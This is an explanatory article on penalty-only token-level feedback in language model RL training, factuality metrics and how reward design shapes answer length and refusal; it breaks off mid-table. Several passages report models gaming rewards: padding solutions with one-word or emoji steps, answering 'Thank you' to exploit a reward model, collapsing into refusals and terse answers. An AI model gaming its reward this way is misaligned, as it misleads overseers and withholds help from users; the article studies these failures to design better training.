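# Penalty-only token-level feedback in language model training and its effect on answer length and informativeness

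## Background: token-level penalties in policy-gradient training

Penalty-only token-level feedback is a training signal for language models. A checker, usually another language model, marks the exact words where an answer went wrong. The training algorithm then lowers the probability of those words and gives no feedback on the rest. Researchers have studied this method mostly as a way to reduce hallucination, the production of statements that the available evidence contradicts or fails to support. Its appeal is that it targets the mistake precisely. But because the model is penalized for errors and not rewarded for correct statements, it may learn to state less, which would reduce its errors without increasing the number of things it gets right.

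Suppose a model uses a company's annual report to answer a question about the company's results. It writes, "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, to $820 million. Weaker sales in Europe accounted for most of the fall, and the dividend stayed unchanged." The report supports all of this except the percentage, which should be 14.1%. This example expands on one used in *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) to explain the training method of the same name.

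### How a model produces an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "11.4%" might take up four of them. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the rule behind this: the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$,

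$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

A language model's vocabulary includes an end-of-answer token. In the formal set-up of *OPPO* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to single tokens, generation stops the first time this token appears, within a maximum length. Apart from that limit, no separate mechanism sets the length of an answer. At every position, the model chooses between the end token and every other token, so small changes in the end token's probability add up. If that probability were a constant 1%, answers would average about 100 tokens; at 2%, they would average about 50. Real models do not end answers at a constant rate, but the example shows why training can change length unintentionally.

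### The policy-gradient update

A policy-gradient method trains a model on its own output. The model samples an answer, a scoring procedure rates it, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that well-rated choices become more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The scoring procedure can be a fixed rule, a second model that checks facts, or a reward model that predicts human preferences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the update to one product:

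$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the sampled token $y_t$ more likely, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The parameters move in that direction when the advantage $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. When it is zero, the token contributes nothing. Since the probabilities at a position sum to one, any probability the sampled token loses goes to other tokens.

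A reward is the score given to a token, a statement or a whole answer. The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. The advantage is usually the return minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return at that point. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token makes updates less noisy without changing their average.

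A penalty affects different tokens depending on whether it is applied as a reward or as an advantage. If the trainer assigns a reward of −1 to the wrong percentage in the revenue answer and 0 to everything else, every token before the percentage has a return of −1, including the correct words "Total revenue declined by", while every token after it has a return of 0. Without a baseline, the update lowers the probability of the whole opening of the sentence. If the trainer instead writes −1 directly into the advantage of the percentage, only that figure contributes to the update, although the change can still affect other contexts because all tokens share the same parameters. The description "a penalty of −1 on wrong tokens" could therefore refer to either of two quite different training methods.

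### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same samples often led to destructively large changes. Their method tracks the ratio of a token's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and cuts off the token's contribution once the ratio has moved past a limit in the intended direction. A typical limit is 20%. If the first token of the wrong percentage had a probability of 0.5 and a negative advantage, it would stop contributing once its probability fell below 0.4, until the next batch reset the comparison. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit. PPO usually computes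 advantages with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward at each token, so each token can have its own advantage even when the only actual reward arrives at the end.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, gives two reasons: the value function is typically another model of about the same size, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each of them, and uses the group as its own yardstick. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token $t$ of answer $i$ receives the advantage

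$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model gives eight answers to the revenue question, and the reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are faultless, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a faultless answer gets roughly +1.73 and each token of a faulty one gets −0.58. If six are faultless, each token of a faultless answer gets +0.58 and each token of a faulty one gets −1.73. If all eight are faulty, the rewards do not differ, so the group gives no signal.

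The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the same advantage has a larger effect on each token of a short answer than of a long one. In a worked example by Lambert, two answers of four and seven tokens have the same advantage, but their gradients per token are 0.25 and 0.14. When the advantage is negative, a long faulty answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Any study of how penalties affect length must account for this averaging, because it can itself favour longer or shorter answers.

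*DeepSeekMath* describes a second variant of GRPO that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after that token. GRPO can therefore use finer feedback, although most of its users give one score per answer.

### One score for the answer, or feedback on single tokens

In the revenue answer, four tokens out of perhaps forty are wrong. A whole-answer score of 0 gives all forty the same negative advantage, so the update lowers the probability of "$820 million" and "Europe" as well as "11.4%". Li and colleagues write this part of the update as a single negative number multiplying two sums, one over the wrong factual tokens and one over the correct ones. When errors are rare, the sum over correct tokens has far more terms, and they argue that it can dominate the update and push the model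 towards overly cautious answers. A token-level penalty keeps only the sum over wrong tokens. Their penalty covers less than a whole claim, which is the smallest statement that a checker can test against the evidence. In the claim about declining revenue, it applies only to "11.4%".

Criticism of whole-answer scores predates GRPO. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) pointed out that one reward for a long text is a sparse signal, and that human annotators struggle to compare two outputs when each contains a mixture of faults. Marking the location of each error tells the trainer which part has which problem. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on which tokens or steps deserve credit for an outcome. Zhang describes the shared advantage in GRPO as crude but workable for shorter outputs. The problem grows with length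 because, in a task with many steps, one wrong action early on brings the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it.

With a whole-answer score, much of the undeserved penalty on correct tokens still cancels over many samples, because "$820 million" also appears in answers whose percentage is right, where it gets a positive advantage. The remaining problem is noise. *OPPO* points out that an advantage that is constant across an answer spreads the randomness of the final score over every position, while token-level estimates concentrate the signal on the tokens responsible for the score. The argument for token-level feedback is therefore mainly about efficiency, and its strength depends on how rare errors are within an answer and how common they are across answers.

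In a pilot study, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must rest on numerical evidence. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one faulty answer. Groups with five or more faulty answers accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

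An answer of 200 tokens would thus contain five or six wrong tokens on average, and a whole-answer penalty would also fall on the more than 190 other tokens. The figure for groups is less striking than it looks because it depends on group size. If each answer independently had a 31% chance of containing an error, about 95% of groups of eight would contain at least one faulty answer. The concentration of errors in mostly faulty groups is more informative. The model gets some questions wrong nearly every time, and on those a right-or-wrong score for the whole answer often shows little or no difference between answers, while token-level marks still locate the errors.

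These results come from one small model answering questions full of numbers, where a single misread digit makes an answer faulty. They also depend on an imperfect automatic evaluator, assuming the pilot used the same one as the rest of the paper. When human annotators reviewed 90 samples from three datasets, they found that the evaluator had caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were wrong. It therefore probably overstates the error rate a little, but this would not change the basic pattern of few wrong tokens spread over many answers.

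### Penalty-only feedback

Once an error has been located, its tokens get a negative number, but the other tokens still need a value. The simplest choice is penalty-only feedback, which gives them all zero. In the revenue answer, "11.4%" gets −1, and the correct revenue total, the remark about Europe and the dividend all get 0. An answer with the correct 14.1% gets 0 throughout, and so does an answer that never mentions a percentage, so the feedback doesn't favour stating the right figure over leaving it out.

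By comparison, *OPPO* treats the change in the expected final score when the model adds a token as the ideal advantage. Suppose the final score is 1 for an answer that gives the right percentage and 0 for any other, and the model has a 40% chance of giving the right one. Writing the wrong figure, "11.4%", takes the expected score from 0.4 to 0, an advantage of −0.4. Writing the correct figure, "14.1%", takes it from 0.4 to 1, an advantage of +0.6. Moving on without a figure has an advantage of −0.4, the same as the error. This feedback separates the correct figure from the omission, but only because the final score required a figure. If the score had only counted errors, the omission would also have had an advantage of +0.6, because assigning credit more finely can't add a preference for content that the final score lacks.

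Whether feedback is penalty-only also depends on whether one looks at the rewards or the advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if faulty answers receive −1 and the rest receive 0, the faulty answers get a negative advantage and the others get a positive one. Feedback is strictly penalty-only when the zeros remain zero in the update, as they do when a trainer sets the advantages token by token. Li and colleagues set advantages this way, but they also give correct tokens a positive advantage to offset the penalties because, they write, penalty-only feedback "may encourage" shorter or less informative responses.

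"Shorter or less informative" covers several outcomes that can occur independently. Training might produce shorter answers, answers with fewer facts, or answers with more hedging and refusal.

An answer can get shorter without losing facts. For example, "Revenue down 14.1% in 2024 to $820 million, mostly Europe; dividend unchanged" has about half the words of the original and all of its content. If "declined by 11.4% in 2024" becomes "declined noticeably over the course of 2024", the answer loses a fact but stays the same length, and the checker has no figure to mark as wrong. Hedging can even make an answer longer. "Revenue appears to have declined by roughly 11.4%, although readers may wish to confirm this" keeps the false figure and adds a caution. Whether it escapes the penalty depends on how the checker treats hedged statements. An outright refusal shortens the answer and removes its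 content, so a few refusals can lower the averages for length and for facts even if the other answers don't change.

An experiment that tracks only one of these quantities does not show how the others changed. Li and colleagues, for instance, measure informativeness by counting claims and publish no figures for length or refusal, so a drop in their score could come from shorter answers that omit details, vaguer answers of the same length, or refusals. Some drops are also desirable. If the annual report had contained no percentage, removing "11.4%" would have been the right correction, even though the corrected answer would have been four tokens shorter and contained one fewer claim.

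## How length, informativeness and padding are measured

Studies of penalty-only feedback count different things, and their conclusions depend on what they count. If a score ignores omissions, an answer with two correct facts scores higher than one with nineteen correct facts and one error. A model can raise its score by stating the obvious when the measure counts facts regardless of their importance.

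### Length, fact counts and answer rates

Token length is the easiest quantity to record but a poor guide to content. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) collected short biographies from three commercial systems. ChatGPT's averaged 154.5 words, in which human annotators found 34.7 facts, while those from the search engine PerplexityAI averaged 151.0 words and contained 40.8 facts. Invented claims also lengthen an answer, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measures an answer's level of detail by its number of supported claims.

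It helps to count correct and incorrect facts separately. If the share of correct facts rises from 90% to 100%, the model may have corrected its errors, deleted them, or deleted nearly everything, and only the two counts together distinguish these cases. However, facts counted as incorrect are often only unconfirmed. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators checked 320 claims against web search results and found that 55% were supported and only 2.8% were contradicted. The evidence for the rest was inconclusive, and *VERISCORE* puts those claims in the same category as the contradicted ones. Under such a rule, a model can lower its error count by leaving out true but obscure facts. The problem is smaller when the model must answer from a supplied document, because its claims are then checked against that document.

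The share of questions answered is the proportion of prompts that the model does not decline. In the biography task, it was 99.5% for InstructGPT and 85.8% for ChatGPT. The refusal detector in the official FActScore code is off by default, and its generic version flags only answers that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more".

### FActScore, with and without its length penalty

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. Every claim counts equally. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals.

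Min and colleagues warn that this score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by giving fewer facts or refusing more often. In their data, accuracy was lower towards the end of a biography, so cutting off the ending would raise the score without the model learning anything. ChatGPT's score also fell from 80% on well-known people to 16% on obscure ones, so refusing to discuss obscure people would also raise its overall score.

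*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the case for a length penalty: without one, a single correct fact earns 100%, while an answer with 99 correct facts out of a hundred earns 99%. The official code multiplies the score of an answer with $N$ claims by

$$p(N) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 10,\\ e^{\,1-10/N} & \text{if } N \le 10. \end{cases}$$

FActScore's length penalty multiplies the score by 0.89 for an answer with nine claims, 0.37 for five and 0.018 for two. It has no effect above ten claims, so it would not lower the score of a model whose answers shrank from sixty claims to eleven. The code returns the score both with and without the penalty, and a result labelled only "FActScore" could be either.

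### Precision combined with a target number of facts

Proper recall would require a list of everything a good answer should contain. SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the list with a target number of facts, $K$. VeriScore, the measure of Song and colleagues, adopts the same formula but counts only claims that a checker could verify, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. With $S$ supported claims out of $N$,

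$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and the score is 0 when $S = 0$. This average of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer needs both. Supported claims beyond $K$ add nothing to recall, which limits the gain from padding once an answer has reached the target.

Song and colleagues set $K$, for each type of task, to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models they compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which can only be equal or lower and so makes full recall easier to reach. Both take $K$ from the models being tested, so if training had already made those models terse, terse answers would count as complete.

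Chen and colleagues reject this kind of recall and report $S$ directly. They object that $K$ is a semi-arbitrary constant and that recall can exceed 1. The formula above caps recall at 1, so only the first objection applies to it.

### Faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score

Li and colleagues, whose BALTO experiments include a direct test of penalty-only feedback, use three measures:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of test answers that contain no hallucinated claim. One wrong claim among twenty makes the whole answer unfaithful.
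- **Informativeness** is the share of test answers that contain at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.
- **Q-Score** is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness.

The untrained model always scores 100% on informativeness because its own answers are the reference, so its Q-Score equals its faithfulness. This biases comparisons with trained models in the untrained model's favor. If training changed nothing and the model answered every question again by random sampling, the new answer would have more claims than the old one about as often as it had fewer, so informativeness would be 50% plus half the share of ties. Ties are rare with long answers, so a score of 55% could mean that the model had lost no content. Comparisons between two trained models are more reliable because both are scored against the same reference answers.

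Informativeness also counts true and false claims alike. If a model removes two false claims from a twenty-claim answer and keeps the other eighteen, it has done what its trainers wanted, but it scores 0 on that question, the same as if it had kept only one claim.

Q-Score multiplies two averages, so it is not the share of answers that are both faithful and informative. If half of a model's answers are error-free but short and the other half are long but faulty, both averages are 50% and the Q-Score is 25%, although no answer is good on both counts. The Q-Score is also 25% if half the answers are both error-free and long and the rest are faulty and short.

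Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, measure informativeness as the average number of knowledge units in a test answer, as counted by GPT-4o. Their method, RLFKV, breaks financial answers into these units, each consisting of an entity, a metric, a value and a date. In training, they instead use the threshold that Li and colleagues use in testing, so an answer earns the informativeness reward if it has at least as many units as the untrained model's answer.

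An average and a threshold can give very different results. Suppose the average falls from 13 units to 12. If every answer lost one unit, informativeness as Li and colleagues define it would be 0%. If one answer in thirteen became a refusal and the rest stayed the same, it would be 92%. The two groups' faithfulness figures are not comparable either, because Yin and colleagues have GPT-4o score each answer 100 if it is fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it contains significant errors.

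### Preference between two answers

A judge model can also read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Li and colleagues use DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge. They show it each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts, because judges can favour an answer for its position. Chen and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each trained model with the model it started from.

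A judge can detect irrelevance or padding that a claim count misses, but it may overlook errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to its non-reasoning counterpart in 68% of comparisons, although only 38.3% of QwQ's claims were supported, compared with 51.4% of the other model's. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9), so GPT-4o may have preferred them for their detail, but a win rate doesn't show which quality decided the preference.

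### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how a company performed in 2024, and the untrained model's answer contains 20 claims. Three other models respond:

- The short answer makes 2 correct claims and no errors.
- The full answer makes 18 correct claims and 2 wrong ones.
- The padded answer makes 20 correct claims, but 10 are trivial, such as "the company publishes an annual report" and "2024 had four quarters".

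If each model answered every question in the same way, and $K$ were 20, the scores would be as follows.

| Measure | Short | Full | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| FActScore without length penalty (%) | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| FActScore with length penalty (%) | 1.8 | 90 | 100 |
| F1@20 (%) | 18.2 | 90 | 100 |
| Faithfulness (%) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Informativeness (%) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
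| Q-Score (%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Knowledge units | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Faithfulness and FActScore without the length penalty do not reflect how short the first answer is. The length penalty, F1@20 and informativeness do. Q-Score does too, but it gives both the first answer and the full answer 0, although most readers would find the full answer far more useful.

Only the count of knowledge units detects the padding, and most of the other measures rank the padded answer first. The count of 10 assumes that GPT-4o applies the definition strictly and excludes trivial claims, which have no value or date to complete a unit. Adding ten accurate but unrequested figures would bring the count back to 20. A preference judge might rank either the full or the padded answer first, depending on how heavily it penalizes two errors.

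### Limits of claim counting

Padding raises the number of claims and also dilutes errors. Adding twenty trivial but correct claims to the full answer would lift its precision from 90% to 95%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden would get a perfect score if it just repeated "Biden is a human" ten times. Irrelevant claims are a separate problem. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article and scores highly on both accuracy and detail. They saw a milder version of this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model called him an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

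Human scoring caught some of this. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and judging by the published percentages, such claims counted against the score. The automated version has only two labels, supported and not supported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a step in SAFE that filters out irrelevant facts, but Song and colleagues found that this step also removed claims worth checking. SAFE's extraction step produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one description of a museum into four overlapping statements.

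The last example also shows a weakness in counting claims: the number depends on how the extractor divides the text. Li and colleagues ask their evaluator for "informational sentences", so three figures in one sentence may count as one claim, while the same figures in three sentences may count as three. A change in writing style could therefore change the measured informativeness even if the content stays the same. In Li and colleagues' human check, the evaluator found 88.8% of the claims.

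Scores that weight every fact equally, such as FActScore, don't show which facts are missing. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 queries and had a model delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each. For instance, an answer about the number of planets might list them all but omit "eight". FActScore stayed about the same after a deletion and fell by only 5–7% after a falsification. A penalty that taught a model to avoid the risky central fact and keep the safe background would barely change such a score.

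CORE counters padding by removing repeated claims and claims that are true of almost any subject of the same kind. Applying it before F1@20 would cut the padded answer to 10 claims and its score to 66.7%, below the full answer's 90%. Wanner and colleagues instead label claims as vital, okay or less important, and compute precision and recall only on the vital ones.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores an answer against a list of points it should cover. A covered point earns 1, a partly covered point earns less, a missing point earns 0, and a contradicted point earns a negative score. Fixed weights for each level of importance stop minor background points from outweighing the essential ones. This scoring separates omission from error, which is the distinction that matters most for penalty-only feedback. Padding that covers nothing on the list earns nothing.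 The drawback is that every question needs its own list.

### One judge for training and testing

Li and colleagues use the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to mark claims during training and to measure faithfulness and informativeness afterwards. If the model misses some kind of error, training does not penalize that error and may make it more common, and the evaluation misses it too. They use this model for all the reinforcement-learning methods they compare, but the comparison is fair only if every method benefits equally from the errors the model misses. Their win rates come from a different model, and their accuracy figures on one dataset come from a fixed matching rule, so those results offer a partial check.

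Yin and colleagues train with Qwen3-32B and test with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also use different underlying models for training and testing, but they keep VeriScore's procedure in both. Any weakness in that procedure, such as its failure to account for relevance, therefore affects both stages, and detecting it depends on their GPT-4o win rate.

Absolute scores from different judges are not interchangeable, but different judges can still rank models in the same order. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) had several models check the claims in PerplexityAI's biographies. Human annotators had scored these at 71.5%, while a Qwen model gave 52.6% and an Olmo model 82.4%. Yet when Lage and Ostermann ranked ten language models with open judges they had chosen, the order matched the original one. This supports comparing ordinary models by rank, but it does not extend to a model trained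 to score well with one of the judges.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a direct test of whether a judge can be exploited. The test appends a sentence that changes no fact, such as "The summary entails information in the document", and compares the scores before and after.

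## Theory: when total reward favours a shorter answer

Penalty-only feedback may shorten answers because each added claim lowers the expected total reward. Suppose a false claim receives a reward of −1, a true claim receives 0, and each claim has a 10% chance of being false. An answer with 20 claims then has an expected total of −2, one with five claims has −0.5, and an empty answer has 0. Training that raises the total reward would push the model towards saying nothing. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in later worked examples that don't name a source.

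The same holds at every point within an answer. After each claim, the model can end the answer or continue. Ending gives a reward of 0 from then on. Adding another claim with error chance $q$ gives −$q$ on average, plus the expected reward for the rest of the answer, which can't be above 0. Ending is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever $q > 0$, whatever the size of the penalty. A checker that sometimes flags true claims strengthens the incentive to stop, because even well-known facts then carry an expected penalty.

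The argument depends on the number of claims in an answer rather than its length in tokens. A 300-word answer with no checkable claims also totals 0, the same as an empty answer. The argument also assumes that the model can't tell which of its claims are false. If it could, it would drop the two false claims and keep the other 18, and that answer would also total 0.

Scoring the whole answer can also favour shorter answers, but how strongly depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of claims are correct and errors are independent. If an answer scores 1 for having no errors and 0 otherwise, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of scoring 1, while an answer with twenty has a 12% chance. If the score is the share of claims that are correct, the expected score is 90% at either length, and shortening the answer raises it only when the model leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong.

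### Early termination in other reinforcement learning

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already described this problem in simulated robots that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether each step came from the expert or the agent, and a formula turns that estimate into a reward. The usual software gave zero reward once an episode had ended. Under a common formula that produces only negative rewards, the agent therefore gains by ending the episode, while another common formula produces only positive rewards and so favours keeping the episode going.

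Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal, and the expert goes straight to the goal. With their reward values, which are all positive or close to zero, the direct route returns about 0.77, while going back and forth once first returns about 1.06, so the agent does better by delaying. In another test, they replaced the discriminator with one that gave the same output for every step, so the reward contained no information about the expert. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright.

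*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning algorithms, includes a three-state task in two versions. The best policy is to continue until time runs out in the version where every reward is +1, and to end immediately in the version where every reward is −1.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that negative rewards worked well in simple grid worlds where an episode could end only when the agent completed the task, but produced shorter episodes and a lower success rate in a task with several ways to end. A language model is in the second situation because it can produce the end-of-answer token at any point, whether or not it has answered the question.

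The comparison is inexact because those agents received a negative reward at every step, while penalty-only feedback gives 0 for correct claims, so the expected loss per claim is only as large as the risk of error. But the remedy still applies. Kostrikov and colleagues had the algorithm learn a reward for the ended state instead of leaving it at zero, and several of the proposals below also change the value of ending early.

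### A fixed reward for each correct claim

Now suppose the checker also gives a fixed reward $b$ for each correct claim. A claim with error chance $q$ is worth adding when

$$(1-q)\,b - q > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{b}{1+b}.$$

The model should accept a risk of up to 50% per claim if the reward $b$ is 1, about 23% if $b$ is 0.3, and about 9% if $b$ is 0.1. In the example with a 10% risk per claim, the empty answer is therefore still best when $b$ is 0.1. When $b$ is 0.3, each claim adds 0.17 on average, so the 20-claim answer has an expected total of 3.4.

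The same threshold appears in research on when a model should decline a question. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, deducts $c$ for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, a result known as Chow's rule after a 1970 paper. Dividing all the rewards by $c$ gives the formula above, with $b = 1/c$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same kind of rule and warns that the threshold describes ideal behaviour. A trained model may misjudge its chance of being right or fail to optimize the reward fully.

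*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers prompted leading models with the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. The models refused more often as the penalty grew, but they did not maximize the stated reward. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Why the same reward pays for padding

If a claim is almost certainly true, $q$ is near zero and the expected gain is close to $b$, whether or not anyone needs the claim. With $b$ at 0.3, fifty statements like "2024 had four quarters" would add 15 to the total, and only the maximum length limits the gain.

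Giving $b$ for each correct claim and −1 for each false one is the same as giving $b$ for every claim and then deducting $1+b$ for each false one. A fixed positive reward for correct claims therefore partly rewards length.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this kind of padding in mathematics. They trained a model with PPO, using a process reward model to score each reasoning step. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote a long run of tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji. The filler steps shown earned only 0.12 to 0.20 each, while the opening steps earned more than 0.9 each, but the whole solution had a return of 146.

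In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to summing step rewards, which lets the return grow with the number of steps. They instead define the return as the lowest of the remaining step rewards, so extra safe steps add nothing. However, this doesn't prevent answers that are too short. Their model eventually learned to reply "Thank you" or nothing at all, because the process reward model gave such steps high scores even though no solution followed.

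### Rewards that change the best length

One remedy is to give a smaller reward for each additional claim. Suppose the $n$th claim receives a reward of $1/n$ if correct and a penalty of 1 if false. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, adding claims raises the expected total reward only up to the eighth claim. With a 1% chance, it does so up to the 98th, so this remedy limits padding without ruling it out.

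*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues, uses a reward of this type. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is $F/(T+1)$ plus a small multiple of $\log(1+F)$ and a term for relevance. If we ignore relevance and set the multiple to 0.01, one of the values they tested, adding a claim to an answer with five correct claims and no errors raises the expected reward when the claim's chance of being wrong is below about 18%. With twenty correct claims, the limit is about 6%. Raising the multiple to 0.1 moves these limits to about 25% and 14%. At both settings, the limit falls as an error-free answer grows.

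Rewarding a minimum number of claims has a different effect. Suppose an answer earns a bonus if it contains at least 20 claims, true or false. If each claim has a 10% chance of incurring a penalty of 1, 20 claims incur an average total penalty of 2. An empty answer therefore still has the highest expected reward if the bonus is below 2. With a larger bonus, the best answer contains exactly 20 claims, chosen because they are the least likely to be penalised.

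A final reward for correctness or completeness can make it worth risking penalties on steps that help answer the question. One of Gao and colleagues' fixes for padding, called Clip, caps every step reward at zero, so most steps receive nothing and poor ones receive a negative reward. On its own, this is penalty-only feedback, and an empty solution would be optimal. But they also gave a correct final answer five times the weight of the step rewards. A solution with a 50% chance of success therefore has a higher expected reward than an empty one if its expected step penalties are below 2.5. Their other fix, Delta, subtracts the next step's reward from each step's reward. The intermediate terms cancel when summed, so the return from any step before the last is that step's own reward plus the final reward, however many steps follow. Both fixes require a final answer that can be checked, so for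 an open question, someone would first have to define what a complete answer contains.

Trainers can also change the reward for refusing. In general, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above 10%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rewards for correct and wrong short answers but gives 1 for "I don't know". This raises the threshold to 100%, so the reward alone never favours answering over refusing.

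*CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the refusal reward for each question by counting the right and wrong answers among the model's attempts. When the attempts are reliably correct, it lowers the reward, below zero if necessary. If every attempt is a refusal, there are no answers to count and the group gives no signal, so this method can't by itself fix a model that already refuses every time. Penalizing refusals also doesn't stop a model from giving one safe fact and then stopping.

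### Staying close to the starting model

Many trainers add a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model and is scaled by a coefficient, $\beta$. This discourages the model from always refusing but can't rule it out, because the penalty for always refusing is finite. If the starting model refuses 1% of the time, that penalty is $\beta \ln 100$, or about 4.6$\beta$. If an attempted answer's average reward is also 2 lower than a refusal's, always refusing earns more total reward than the starting model's behaviour for any $\beta$ below about 0.43. Che and colleagues derive the general form of this limit and put typical coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05.

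They also show that the KL penalty can fail during training. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the pull from the reward and the pull back towards the starting model shrink by the same factor. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering every question lost reward on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

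A control run removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering the easy ones as well, which Chow's rule alone would not predict. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. These experiments used a deliberately unfavourable mixture of questions and reduced refusal to a single-token choice, so they don't establish how often ordinary training collapses.

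Chen, Asai and colleagues kept their model's answers informative by raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.003. At the lower value, the model earned reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Both values are far too small to prevent a collapse in the simple calculation above. The stronger penalty may have worked by slowing the change, since they also stopped training early when other abilities declined.

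### Adding a constant to the reward

In GRPO, adding the same constant to every whole-answer reward doesn't change the advantages, because the group's mean shifts by that constant and the standard deviation stays the same. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, proves this and shows that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number doesn't change the advantages either. A trainer therefore can't remove the incentive for silence by adding a constant that makes every reward positive.

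The table gives the reward for four answers to one prompt, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Answer | −1 per false claim | The same, plus 10 | −1 per false claim, +0.3 per correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|
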